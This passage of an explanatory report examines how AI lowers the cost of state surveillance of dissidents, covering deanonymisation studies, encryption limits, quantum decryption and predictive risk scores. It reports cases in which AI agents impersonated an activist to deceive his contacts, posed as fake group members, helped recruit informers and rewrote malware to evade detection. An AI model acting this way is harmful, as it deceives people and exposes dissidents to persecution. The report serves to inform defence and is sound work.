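| Identifying phrases deleted | 35% | 55% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34% | 57% |

A critic has to plan for the strongest model the police might use, so the right-hand column matters more. False details, one of the two best defences, still left more than half of the people exposed to Kimi K3. Some models noticed the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors, and kept the candidate whom the remaining facts supported. False details also weaken the criticism, because an accusation against a hospital loses its force if the hospital and the year are wrong. When a model had the right person in its search results and still made a mistake, it named someone else 82 per cent of the time. In a police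 state, the police might visit that person instead.

The deletion result is more encouraging than it looks. Wen and Li trained a small open-weight model to choose the phrases, using records of how the attacking models had searched. The model altered less than 3 per cent of the characters, and a version of it could presumably run on a home computer.

### Separate accounts, masks and phones left at home

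Some people abandon an account and start again. Lermen and colleagues simulated this by splitting the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an older and a newer set, at least a year apart. Their software then searched for each user's newer set among 10,000 candidates. It correctly matched about a third of the users, and 99 per cent of the matches it made were correct.

The software did far worse with less information. In a test with 9,781 film fans, it had to match what each person had written in one set of communities with what they had written in another, using only their opinions about films. At the same precision, it identified 2.8 per cent of them. Separate accounts can therefore protect anonymity if each one reveals very little, although police would not limit themselves to opinions about films.

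None of these studies measured how often physical defences work. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention Hong Kong protesters who used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, Russian activists who tried "dazzle" make-up, and people who leave their phones at home. A mask hides part of the face but doesn't stop a phone from recording the journey, and leaving the phone at home doesn't hide the face. Neither helps if a camera films the protester putting on the mask outside her front door. These measures probably help most when the police have no other reason to look at someone.

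### One slip, and years of small clues

Police need only one mistake to identify an anonymous critic. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk in chatbot conversations. It used software to match unnamed conversations to earlier ones from known users, and counted a user as identified if the software linked even one correctly. The software identified 50 to 75 per cent of programmers using coding assistants and up to 10 per cent of general chatbot users. It also wrongly matched about 10 per cent of people who were not in its records to known users, which is too many errors for a fair trial but perhaps not for a political police force. Rewriting the text barely changed the results, because one conversation that can still be linked is enough to identify a person.

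If each post has an independent chance *p* of giving its author away, the chance that at least one of *n* posts does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1 per cent per post, this is 63 per cent after 100 posts and 95 per cent after 300. If rewriting the posts halved the risk of each, these figures would fall to 39 and 78 per cent. The risks are not actually independent, since people who are careful in one post tend to be careful in the next, so careful people should do better than the formula predicts. But once the police have linked one post to a person, they know who wrote everything else under the same pseudonym, including the careful posts. Deleting a revealing post does not help if someone has already copied it.

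Anonymous critics can also be identified without slipping up, from a combination of remarks that are each harmless alone. For example, an anonymous writer in a country of 50 million people might mention that she is a nurse. If about one person in 200 is a nurse, that leaves 250,000 candidates. If she also mentions her city, which holds 2 per cent of the population, 5,000 remain. She has twins, as perhaps one adult in 50 does, and grew up in a particular province, as one in 20 did. Only about five people fit all of these details, and a complaint about a broken wrist last March would probably identify her.

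Experiments also show that people become easier to identify as they reveal more. For *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave language models a few film ratings by one person, with some of the scores and dates altered, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous Netflix customers had made them. OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right customer 79 per cent of the time from two ratings and 99 per cent from eight. Lermen and colleagues matched film fans across two places on Reddit. With 90 per cent of matches correct, they identified 3 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Readers usually come to trust critics who run an anonymous channel for years, and these critics are much easier to find than someone who speaks once, briefly and away from cameras.

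Old clues can also identify people. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search records with the users' names removed. About twenty years later, Ko and colleagues gave a model with web access 40 of these search histories, chosen because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The model identified ten of the users, and the researchers could confirm each one from public sources.

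## What encryption still protects

Police can match an anonymous critic's words to a person only if they can read the words. Ordinary people's private messages used to be safe mainly because nobody had time to read them, and cheap language models end that protection. End-to-end encryption still protects messages, because language models can't read encrypted text any better than a human clerk could, however many copies the police run.

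### How the scrambling works

Each phone creates a private key, a secret number that never leaves it, and a public key that it shares. When two phones each combine their own private key with the other's public key, they arrive at the same secret without sending it. They scramble their messages with this secret, so the company's servers pass on text that the company cannot read. The Signal Protocol, which other major apps have adopted, also replaces the keys as a conversation goes on. Signal (2026) compares this to a ratchet, which turns only one way. Someone who steals today's keys cannot work back to last month's messages, and loses access to later ones after the phones agree on new keys.

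Encryption's security comes from mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Solving the one behind 2048-bit RSA, a common method, would take many trillions of years, as Metz explains in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. Skill at reading doesn't help an AI model solve such problems, but skill at mathematics might. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two improved attacks by its Claude Mythos Preview model. One weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

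After rumours spread in late November that AI had broken RSA, Anthropic published a method that a future quantum computer might instead use to attack two newer standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Signal combines ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker would have to break both. However, The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* quotes Germany's cybersecurity agency, which could not rule out that AI might undermine current encryption, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks it would be a miracle if all of today's methods survived.

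Faulty code is probably the more immediate danger. Mythos Preview also found programming errors in several major encryption libraries, which can let an attacker get around the encryption without any new mathematics. Developers can use the same models to find the errors first, but that does little to protect people whose phones no longer receive updates.

### Phones, spyware, backups and bans

A government that cannot break the encryption can take a message before the sender's phone encrypts it or after the receiver's phone decrypts it. The simplest way is to seize a phone. Techlore's *How the FBI Read Signal Messages Without Breaking Signal* (2026) describes a case in which the FBI recovered deleted Signal messages from a suspect's iPhone because its notification database had kept them. AI makes reading seized messages cheaper. Ten years of chats at 100 messages a day come to about 15 million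 tokens, which the small model in the earlier cost example could read for $1.50. An officer still has to get hold of each phone, so seizure works only against chosen targets, though each phone also exposes everyone who wrote to its owner.

Spyware copies the messages remotely, and AI makes this attack less work. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently tied to Russian state espionage, whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The group also took over WhatsApp accounts by linking its own browsers to them as extra devices. It suppressed read receipts so that the owners would not notice, then exported conversations in bulk. The encryption worked as intended throughout, since WhatsApp delivers messages to every linked device. The group's targets included at least two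 former high-level Ukrainian officials. Reducing the work should let a state spy on many more people this way, but the state still needs a way into each device, and wide use gives researchers more chances to catch the malware.

Unencrypted backups can expose a whole population's chats. Many people let their phones copy chats to online storage, and unless the backup is end-to-end encrypted, the storage company can open it, as can a government with power over the company. One order could cover millions of accounts, and language models would let the government read the contents at little expense. A careful person cannot prevent this alone, because the other people in a chat may back up their copies. If a fifth of users kept such backups, independently of each other, 36 per cent of two-person chats and 99 per cent of twenty-person groups would include at least one such user.

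Governments can also ban the apps, as China does with Signal. A ban affects everyone and doesn't require AI. People can often get around it with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. But Mali's interception platform flags VPN users, and looking for a VPN is also risky. An Iranian operator used Claude to build malware pages that posed as tools for evading censorship and were meant to attack only visitors with Iranian internet addresses. Anthropic saw the operator build and test these pages but did not see them used on anyone. Encryption protects people best in a country where almost everyone uses it, because using it there doesn't look suspicious.

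### Scanning on the device

Software on the phone can also inspect a message before the app encrypts it, a method called client-side scanning. To find known images, it converts each picture into a short code that cropping or resizing barely changes, then compares that code with a list of codes for known images. A small language model could instead search messages by meaning. Because users' own phones do the work, scanning everyone who has the software would cost the state very little.

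TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that more than 600 scientists from 34 countries objected to such scanning in an open letter. They argue that the image codes are easy to evade and can lead to false accusations, and that nobody can yet build a detector of unknown abuse images or of adults grooming children with an error rate below a few per cent. In the country of 50 million from the cost example, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of messages would produce 50 million false alarms a day.

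The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection organisation, says that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. That may be true of abuse images from a well-kept list. But the same software would work with any list, so a government could use it against dissent by adding a protest poster, and the phone's owner would have no way to tell.

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation, which critics call Chat Control, that would have let authorities order providers to search private messages, including encrypted ones, for child sexual abuse. Mondaq's *Chat Control* describes what followed. The European Parliament excluded encrypted chats from its position in 2023, and in October 2025 the Danish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, proposed dropping the compulsory orders. A temporary law that let providers voluntarily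 scan unencrypted messages lapsed in April 2026, after Parliament voted 307 to 306 against extending it.

The EU's replacement rules on voluntary scanning, adopted in July, run until April 2028 and expressly exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content from the permanent regulation too, though this could still change before the final text. At the start of December 2026 they were still arguing about how far providers may scan unencrypted chats, with another round of talks due on 8 December.

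The anoni.net community also describes stricter legal duties in India and China. India's 2021 rules require large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message when a court or authorised official orders it, though only for serious offences and without disclosing the content. A service that keeps no record of who forwarded what would struggle to comply. China's Counter-Terrorism Law requires telecom and internet companies to give the police technical interfaces and help with decryption, but a company that never holds the keys cannot decrypt the data.

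Phone makers may create a similar opening without any such law. AI assistants built into a phone's operating system can read whatever is on the screen, including decrypted messages. In November 2026 Signal began blocking assistants such as Google's Gemini and Apple's Siri from taking screenshots of conversations, though SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) adds that Signal still lacks robust tools against them, particularly on Apple's computers. Udbhav Tiwari of Signal warned, in remarks relayed by Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane*, that governments could ask technology companies for the data these assistants collect without needing to break encryption, but he did not describe a case in which this had happened.

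### Informers inside the group

An encrypted group chat delivers every message to every member, so one informer is enough to defeat its protection. Labour once limited the use of informers. Stasi officers had to recruit them, meet them and write up what they said, and could lose one who confessed to a friend. A software persona needs no recruiting, will not confess, and can write in any dialect and belong to hundreds of groups.

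The best-documented state operation of this sort, against Uyghurs in Syria, used AI to recruit human informers. Its operator drew on messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. Anthropic does not explain how the operator extracted the messages, but one account inside each group would have been enough. The operator used the messages to pick out people with money trouble, separated families or fading convictions, and to note who still had relatives in Xinjiang whom the Chinese authorities could pressure.

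The approaches went beyond planning. Claude drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, and during the conversations it translated replies and advised the operator. It also checked the dialect and military vocabulary in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. The operator offered money for reports on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army, but Anthropic does not report that anyone accepted. The report describes a further campaign of bot accounts and mass complaints against Uyghur journalists abroad only as a plan. Claude refused requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas.

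The vendor S2T had prepared such personas. It profiled Iranian and Gulf users and had more than 255 synthetic accounts, and Claude wrote posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for characters on both sides of Iranian politics. An S2T brochure that journalists uncovered in 2023 advertised fake accounts that would join private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, collect the member lists and then attack members' devices. Anthropic banned the Claude account at the pilot stage and found no sign that anyone had used the personas against real targets, so this case is evidence of intent.

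In another of Anthropic's cases, software did hold the conversations. People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had an AI agent clone an activist's Telegram account. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then talked politics with his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows did not realise it wasn't him. The network also compiled dossiers on dozens of people inside Iran from some 52,000 archived messages. A security service could do the same with the account of an activist it had just arrested, whose friends would already trust it.

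Police in the United States have bought personas too. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* describes Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue, whose invented characters engage suspected traffickers as well as "college protesters". One Arizona county signed a $360,000 contract for up to 50 personas, according to Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online*. That is $7,200 each if all 50 are used, including round-the-clock social media monitoring. By the summer of 2024 the product had led to no known arrests. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of personas that post for months to build up a history, then join the Signal groups where protesters organise. Vendors have sold or operators have tried something resembling each part of this scenario.

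The effect on a group depends heavily on its size. East Germany had one informer for every 85 people. The table gives the chance that a group whose members join at random contains at least one informer, both at that share and at an assumed one in 20, which a state might reach by using cheap personas in groups that admit strangers.

| Members | One in 85 informs | One in 20 informs |
|---|---|---|
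| 5 | 6% | 23% |
| 30 | 30% | 79% |
| 200 | 91% | Almost 100% |

Real informers do not join at random, so any group the police care about would do worse than this. But five friends who know each other in person admit no strangers, so software can reach them only by taking over a member's account. Encryption therefore still protects conversations among trusted people fairly well. Organised groups are much more exposed because they have to recruit. Meeting each newcomer in person keeps out the software, though not human informers, and limits growth to the number of people existing members have time to meet.

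A friend can also leak a conversation without meaning to. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* notes that a contact who connects an AI plug-in to their messages passes their friends' words to the company that runs the plug-in. The Foundation regards this mainly as a problem of trust between people, since a contact could always have taken screenshots. But a plug-in can expose messages even when the contact has not decided to betray a friend.

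### Who talks to whom

Encryption leaves much of the metadata exposed. Suppose the teacher from the earlier example calls Awa on Thursday, Awa calls six colleagues within the hour, and all eight phones are near the same mast on Friday evening. Without hearing any of the calls, the police know that there was a meeting, who attended and probably who organised it.

Apps differ in how much of this they keep. A US grand jury subpoenaed Signal about 37 phone numbers, seeking only the dates when each account was created and last connected. Seven of the numbers had no account, and Signal had information for the period in question on only six.

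A state that watches the country's internet traffic can learn more, including who messages whom, without asking Signal. If an app has 10 million users and one in 1,000 receives a message in any given second, about 10,000 phones will receive one in the second after Awa sends hers. Only about ten of those phones would, by chance, also receive one just after her next message, and a phone that still matches after her third is almost certainly the one she is writing to.

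Relay networks make it harder to see who is communicating with whom. Tor, the best known, passes traffic through three computers run by volunteers. The first can see the user's address and the last can see the destination, but none can see both. This slows the connection, and an observer who can see both ends can still link them by comparing the timing. Mix networks go further by delaying messages and releasing them in a different order, and some add dummy traffic, fake messages that look real from outside. A phone that sent one 2-kilobyte packet every second, real or fake, would not reveal when its owner was writing, but it would use about 5 gigabytes of data a month just for sending. One packet every ten seconds would use half a gigabyte, but each message would wait five seconds on average, and a 2-megabyte photograph would take nearly three hours.

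Better AI helps little against a perfectly steady stream, which has no pattern for a model to learn. Users are again hiding in a crowd, but they are protected because they all look identical, not because the police lack time. The crowd therefore has to be large, and delays and data charges keep most people from joining. If only 50 people in a town use the network, police who know that a leaflet's author used it have only 50 suspects.

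None of these tools hides where a phone is. Anthropic found that an account linked to Iran was using Claude to design parts of a domestic surveillance platform combining number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. Such a platform could link two people who parked on the same street every Friday, even if they never sent each other a message.

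## Old messages decrypted or reread years later

A state can keep what it collects, and years later it may be better able to read the material or have new reasons to punish its author. Encrypted traffic that police record today could become readable once someone builds a large quantum computer, which could solve certain mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers can. Other archives, such as phone records, camera footage and old social media posts, were already readable, and language models now make it practical to go through them.

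### How a quantum computer would open a recording

The attack, known as harvest now, decrypt later, targets the step where two phones agree on a shared secret. Most apps do this with an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points and a rule for adding them. The starting point, *G*, is public. Awa's phone picks a secret number *a* and sends the point *A* = *aG*, which is *G* added to itself *a* times. Her colleague's phone picks *b* and sends *B* = *bG*. Each phone multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number, so both arrive at *abG*, the shared secret. Someone recording the exchange sees *G*, *A* and *B*, but needs *a* or *b* to compute *abG*. On the usual 256-bit curves, finding *a* would take an ordinary computer about 2^128 steps.

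In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a much shorter way to calculate the secret number *a*. His method uses the function *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xG* + *yA*. Because *A* is *aG*, this equals (*x* + *ay*)*G*, so the result stays the same whenever *x* rises by *a* and *y* falls by 1. The secret number therefore determines how the function repeats. A quantum computer can apply the function to a vast number of pairs of *x* and *y* at once. Measuring the machine gives only one outcome, but an operation called the quantum Fourier transform makes it likely that this outcome will reveal the pattern, and ordinary arithmetic then gives *a*.

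Shor's algorithm also breaks RSA, which many older web connections used. An RSA public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes. When the powers of a smaller number are divided by *N*, the remainders repeat in a cycle, and the algorithm finds the cycle's length. If *N* is 15 and the smaller number is 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. An ordinary computer cannot find the length of the cycle for a 2048-bit *N*, but a large quantum computer could.

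The phones encrypt the messages themselves with a symmetric cipher such as AES, in which both phones use the same key. This key has no public counterpart for Shor's algorithm to attack. The best known quantum attack is Grover's algorithm, which could find an AES-128 key in about 2^64 guesses, out of 2^128 possible keys. But *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) points out that the machine has to make these guesses one after another. At an optimistic one microsecond per guess, this would take about 585,000 years, and a million machines would finish only a thousand times sooner.

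An attacker would therefore break the key exchange rather than the cipher, use it to work out the cipher's key, and decrypt the messages normally. In *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026) tested every step of this attack except the quantum one. They recorded connections made with four common protocols, supplied the private keys a quantum computer would have calculated, and recovered the text in every case.

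### Forward secrecy and deleted keys

With Signal's ratchet, phones delete each private key after use, so a thief who gets today's keys can't read last month's messages. Modern websites also create fresh keys for each session, and this protection is called forward secrecy. Shor's algorithm, run on a large enough quantum computer, could get around it by calculating the deleted private key from the public key, which is in the recorded traffic.

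Forward secrecy does slow the attack. Under the older RSA method, one calculation opens every recorded session that used the same server key, while forward secrecy forces the attacker to do at least one calculation per session. Signal's ratchet goes further, since it adds a new key each time the conversation switches from one sender to the other and makes each key depend on the ones before it. A chat with 1,000 such switches could need about 1,000 calculations, or six weeks of machine time at an hour each.

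A quantum computer that took an hour to break each key would break fewer than 9,000 a year, and one that took ten minutes would break about 53,000. The first government to own one would have to choose which conversations to decrypt, probably by using metadata to find the people it cared about most. Early quantum decryption would therefore be more like using spyware on selected people than reading everyone's messages.

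### How large a machine, and when

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make errors so often that it takes many physical qubits to produce one reliable one. Researchers have steadily lowered their estimates of how many physical qubits are needed to break encryption. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that an analysis first posted in 2019 put the figure for 2048-bit RSA at about 20 million, and that a Google researcher who co-wrote that analysis cut the estimate twentyfold in May 2025. *Brace for impact* (2025) describes a later design, Pinnacle, that would need fewer than 100,000.

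Three papers from 2026 further changed estimates of what a quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve encryption. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, calculated that a superconducting machine could break Bitcoin's 256-bit curve in minutes. Signal uses a different curve of the same size, so breaking it should take similar computing resources. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), from the company Oratomic, assumes slower qubits made of single atoms. In October, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, proposed a machine built from a type of superconducting qubit that resists one of the two main kinds of error.

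| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google researcher and colleague, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Same Google researcher, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Several days |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Oratomic, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | A few days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
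| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit curve | About 30,000 | 1 hour |

These designs exist only on paper, and the lowest qubit estimates rest on the boldest assumptions. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for Alice & Bob, which develops this type of qubit, assume that a qubit would run for about 100 years without one kind of error. Even the two months required for their easier test problem is far longer than anyone has measured. If the qubits ran for only an hour without that error, they estimate that breaking RSA would take about 45,000 of them. Oratomic puts the best processors of early 2026 at a few hundred physical qubits. ScienceAlert's *Quantum Computers Could Break Encryption Far Sooner Than We Realized* mentions laboratories that control thousands of atoms, but controlling atoms is easier than computing with them for days.

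Expert estimates have also risen. Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 specialists for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. On average, the specialists put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28 to 49 per cent within ten years and 51 to 70 per cent within fifteen. The low and high ends of each range come from interpreting the answers cautiously or generously. The ten-year range was about 19 to 34 per cent a year earlier, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*. The newer report is dated March 2026, so the experts had not seen the October estimate.

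Some press coverage gives 2029 as a possible date for a quantum computer that can break current encryption. According to ExecutiveBiz's *How to Prepare Your Organization for Q-Day*, 2029 is Google's deadline for changing its own encryption, and the American, Canadian and British standards and security agencies are aiming for 2035. These deadlines reflect how much risk each organisation will accept, so they aren't forecasts of when the machine will arrive.

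### A message from June 2021

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test of whether a harvested secret is in danger. Let *x* be the number of years the secret must last, *y* the years it takes to move to encryption that a quantum computer cannot break, and *z* the years until such a computer exists. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some secrets will become readable while they still need to be secret.

Suppose that in June 2021 a woman uses Signal to tell a journalist which army officer leaked a document. The officer will be in danger for 15 years, so *x* = 15. In December 2023 she and the journalist start a new chat with Signal's post-quantum protection, so *y* = 2.5. If a quantum computer that can break the older encryption arrives in June 2035, *z* = 14, and *x* + *y* is 17.5, three and a half years more than *z*. A state could then read the June 2021 message one year too early. A similar secret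 sent just before the switch should stay hidden until December 2038, so the state could read it three and a half years too early. If the computer arrives in June 2040 instead, *z* = 19 and all these secrets will have expired.

The experts' answers imply a roughly 28 to 49 per cent chance that a machine will exist before June 2036, when the officer will be safe. Even if one does, the officer is exposed only if a state recorded the exchange and thinks decrypting it is worth the machine time.

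The hardest number for a dissident to estimate is *x*, the number of years a message must stay secret. A hospital knows roughly how long medical records stay sensitive, but nobody in East Germany in 1953 could have known that a remark about the uprising would be dangerous for another 36 years. With *x* = 36, a message from June 2021 would have to stay secret until 2057, and most of the surveyed experts expect the machine to exist long before then.

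### What Signal and Apple have changed

Signal announced its first post-quantum upgrade, PQXDH, on 19 September 2023. It adds an early version of ML-KEM, the newer method mentioned earlier, which rests on a problem that no known quantum method solves quickly. *Quantum Resistance and the Signal Protocol* (ehrenkret, 2023) explains that Signal kept the elliptic curve as well because someone had used an ordinary computer to break one of the new encryption methods that the US standards agency was testing. The upgrade covered chats started after both people had updated, and Signal planned to move existing chats over later.

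PQXDH protected only the start of a chat. The ratchet that renews the keys still relied on elliptic curves, so an attacker who stole a phone's current keys and later obtained a quantum computer could have read messages sent after the theft. *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) describes the second ratchet that Signal added in October 2025. The new keys are more than 1,000 bytes long, compared with 32 for the old ones, so the app sends them in small pieces spread over many messages. If the other person hasn't updated the app, the chat falls back to the old ratchet. Signal sessions can last for years, so complete coverage depends on a later update that replaces the old sessions.

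Apple announced PQ3, an upgrade for iMessage, in February 2024 and released it with iOS 17.4. Apple's *iMessage with PQ3* describes post-quantum protection at the start of a conversation and during it, with new keys about every 50 messages and at least once a week. Apple added post-quantum protection for web and VPN traffic in iOS 26, but notes that it works only when the server supports it too. Both companies still use older methods to prove who is writing. An impostor would need a quantum computer during the conversation, so recording the traffic for later would not help.

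These upgrades change only what a phone sends from now on. A recording from June 2021 still contains the old public keys, and only the state that holds the recording can delete or re-encrypt it.

### Who stores encrypted traffic

Storage costs would not stop a state from saving encrypted messages to decrypt later. Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimate that keeping 1 per cent of a year's global internet traffic would cost about $1.1 billion a year at commercial prices, not counting the cost of tapping the lines. Text takes up far less space than video. If the country of 50 million in the earlier cost example sent 5 billion encrypted messages a day, each 10 kilobytes including its keys, storing a year's worth would cost about $220,000 a year.

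Documents show that states intercept communications on a large scale and that some allow themselves to keep what they can't read. Internal NSA rules that Snowden leaked in 2013 let the agency retain encrypted communications for as long as they were useful for codebreaking. Russia's Yarovaya laws of 2016 require telecom companies to store the contents of calls and messages for up to six months, and metadata for longer. Six months is much too short to wait for a quantum computer, so decrypting the messages with a future one would require the security services to keep their own copies.

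It remains an assumption that any state is saving ordinary citizens' encrypted chats to decrypt on a future computer. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) cites a joint warning by US agencies that adversaries "may be" targeting critical infrastructure in this way. Google calls such attacks "likely", in a statement quoted in Harper's *Google Warns Quantum Computers Could Obliterate Encryption In New Security Deadline*. Blanco-Romero and colleagues also point to China's target of 1.8 zettabytes of storage by 2025, but this is poor evidence of an archive of intercepted traffic because the target covers all the country's data centres. The lack of a documented case is weak reassurance, because people can't tell when a cable carrying their messages has been tapped.

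### Archives that were always readable

A state can read most of the data it holds on its people without a quantum computer. Unencrypted cloud backups, phone records, seized phones and public posts pile up for years. At the small-model price used earlier, a state could read ten years of a whole country's messages for about $73 million.

A government could also reread old messages whenever its interests changed. An index that officials made in 2019 lists only what they cared about then. A language model works from the original text, so in 2029 the police could use one to find people who spoke warmly of a newly banned group in 2019, even if those people never named it.

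Video takes up more space but is still affordable to store. If each of Moscow's 220,000 connected devices recorded one megabit per second, a year of footage would cost about $10.5 million a year to keep at the commercial price above. A state could save most of that money by keeping only a list of whose face appeared where and when. Global Voices argues that merging cameras with biometric databases and social media monitoring lets a state reconstruct a person's past movements, connections and political activity, and that the state then has less need to show force because people know it can identify them later.

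There is no public evidence that a government has had a language model reread an entire population's archived messages. The documented cases are smaller. The Iranian exile group in Anthropic's report compiled its dossiers from 52,000 archived messages, and Ko and colleagues put names to twenty-year-old AOL searches. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Most of that speech was lawful when the students posted it.

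### When lawful speech becomes an offence

International human rights law forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time. Governments can get around this without an openly retroactive law, for instance by treating an old post that is still online as a new offence. Russia's Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist in November 2023. In early 2024, the independent news site Mediazona reported that a court in Saratov had fined the photographer Inna Mosina 1,500 roubles (about $16) for pictures of rainbow flags on Instagram, which she said she had posted before the ruling. A repeat offence can bring up to four years in prison.

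In November 2023 a Hong Kong court jailed Yuen Ching-ting, a student, for two months over 13 social media posts, the earliest from 2018. She had written most of them while studying in Japan. The colonial-era sedition law that she broke had been in force throughout, but prosecutors had not used it for about half a century until 2020, so few people in 2018 would have thought of it before posting.

A state may not need a criminal charge to act on old writing. In March 2025 US immigration officers detained Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, a year after she co-wrote an article in the student newspaper that criticised the university's response to the war in Gaza. The government had revoked her visa and never charged her with a crime. A federal judge ordered her release in May. No public evidence shows that software found the article.

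In each of these cases the words were public and few, and a single official could have found them by hand. Language models would let officials punish people in the same way even if those people had never attracted their attention, and for private messages as well as public ones. People who trust their present government are also at risk, because the next one inherits its files. Before 1940 the Netherlands recorded citizens' religion in its population registers for ordinary administrative reasons, and the German occupiers used those registers to find Jews.

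All of this makes the middle levels of dissent riskier. Private disbelief leaves no record to reread, but people who trust each other increasingly talk in writing, and a careful speaker now has to guess what any government might punish during the rest of their life. Nobody can predict this well, so the safest response is to write less.

### Deleting the record

Deleting old posts keeps them out of casual searches and makes it harder to claim that an offence is continuing. Many people in Hong Kong deleted posts or whole accounts in the weeks before the national security law took effect on 30 June 2020. But copies that other people hold survive, and a sudden deletion can draw attention.

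Disappearing messages work better because both phones erase each message after a set time. Someone who sends and receives 100 messages a day builds up 365,000 in ten years, but with a one-week timer a seized phone would hold at most about 700. If the app also uses post-quantum encryption, recorded traffic should stay unreadable. The protection fails if someone in the chat takes screenshots, or if the phone keeps a copy elsewhere, as the iPhone's notification database did in the FBI case.

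Retention limits are the only remedy that can cover a whole population, but they work only if the state obeys them. Some states do, at least under pressure. In 2018 the NSA began deleting all the call records it had received under the 2015 law, after finding that it had no right to hold some of them. Mali's interception platform, by contrast, keeps its data indefinitely. Limits also have to cover what software has extracted from the data. If the police delete a man's messages after a year but keep the label "sympathises with strikers", a later government will still have the accusation but not the messages that might have cleared him.

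Deletion also has drawbacks for dissidents. A group that erases its messages every week cannot easily show new members what it agreed, or prove later what an officer threatened to do. Citizens occupied the Stasi's offices in the winter of 1989–90 partly to stop the staff from destroying the files.

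## Predicting who will dissent

Some governments want to predict who will cause trouble so that police can act first. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the internet filter known as the Great Firewall, has worked on software for this. Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk* describes what Vanderbilt University researchers found in a trove that included 100,000 of Geedge's documents. In early 2024, Geedge's staff were building profiles of Chinese citizens from telecom, social media and location data, and they wanted AI to pick out people who might pose a political risk. Tibetan Review's *Chinese company developing AI-powered technology to predict potential dissidents* (2026) quotes minutes of a February 2024 meeting about how to "identify their intent". The work appears to be at the research stage, and US officials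 think the most ambitious version would need more advanced chips than China can probably get.

### How a risk score is built

A risk score is based on signals, facts about a person that the state can observe. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) reports that Chinese predictive policing systems collect signals including texts, calls, payments, flights, mail deliveries, and water and power use. Some signals are much vaguer. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a system that a university in Chongqing designed to monitor petitioners, people who ask officials to put right a wrong. In the rooms where they meet officials, sensors would detect raised voices, cameras would detect emotion in their faces, and the software would warn the police. It would also use "Life Observations", such as whether the petitioner had spread inflammatory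 comments.

The developers then need training labels, which are past cases marked "dissident" or "not dissident", so that the software can learn which signals distinguish the two. Labels for something people hide usually come from police files. *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization*, a study of social media posts, faced the same constraint and compared extremists convicted of terrorism-related offences with people who held similar views but had no such convictions. A state that trains software this way teaches it to recognise people who get caught. A dissident who has escaped notice for ten years is marked "not dissident" in the training data, so the software learns to treat careful habits like hers as innocent.

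The software then combines the signals into a score. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a dissident, so the odds for any given person are 1 to 9,999. If dissidents are five times as likely as everyone else to use a VPN, a VPN user's odds are five times as high. Signing a petition might multiply the odds by 20, and phoning someone already under watch by 10. A person with all three signals would have odds of 1,000 to 9,999, a probability of only about 9 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because people who sign petitions tend to know each other, so the signals are likely to overlap.

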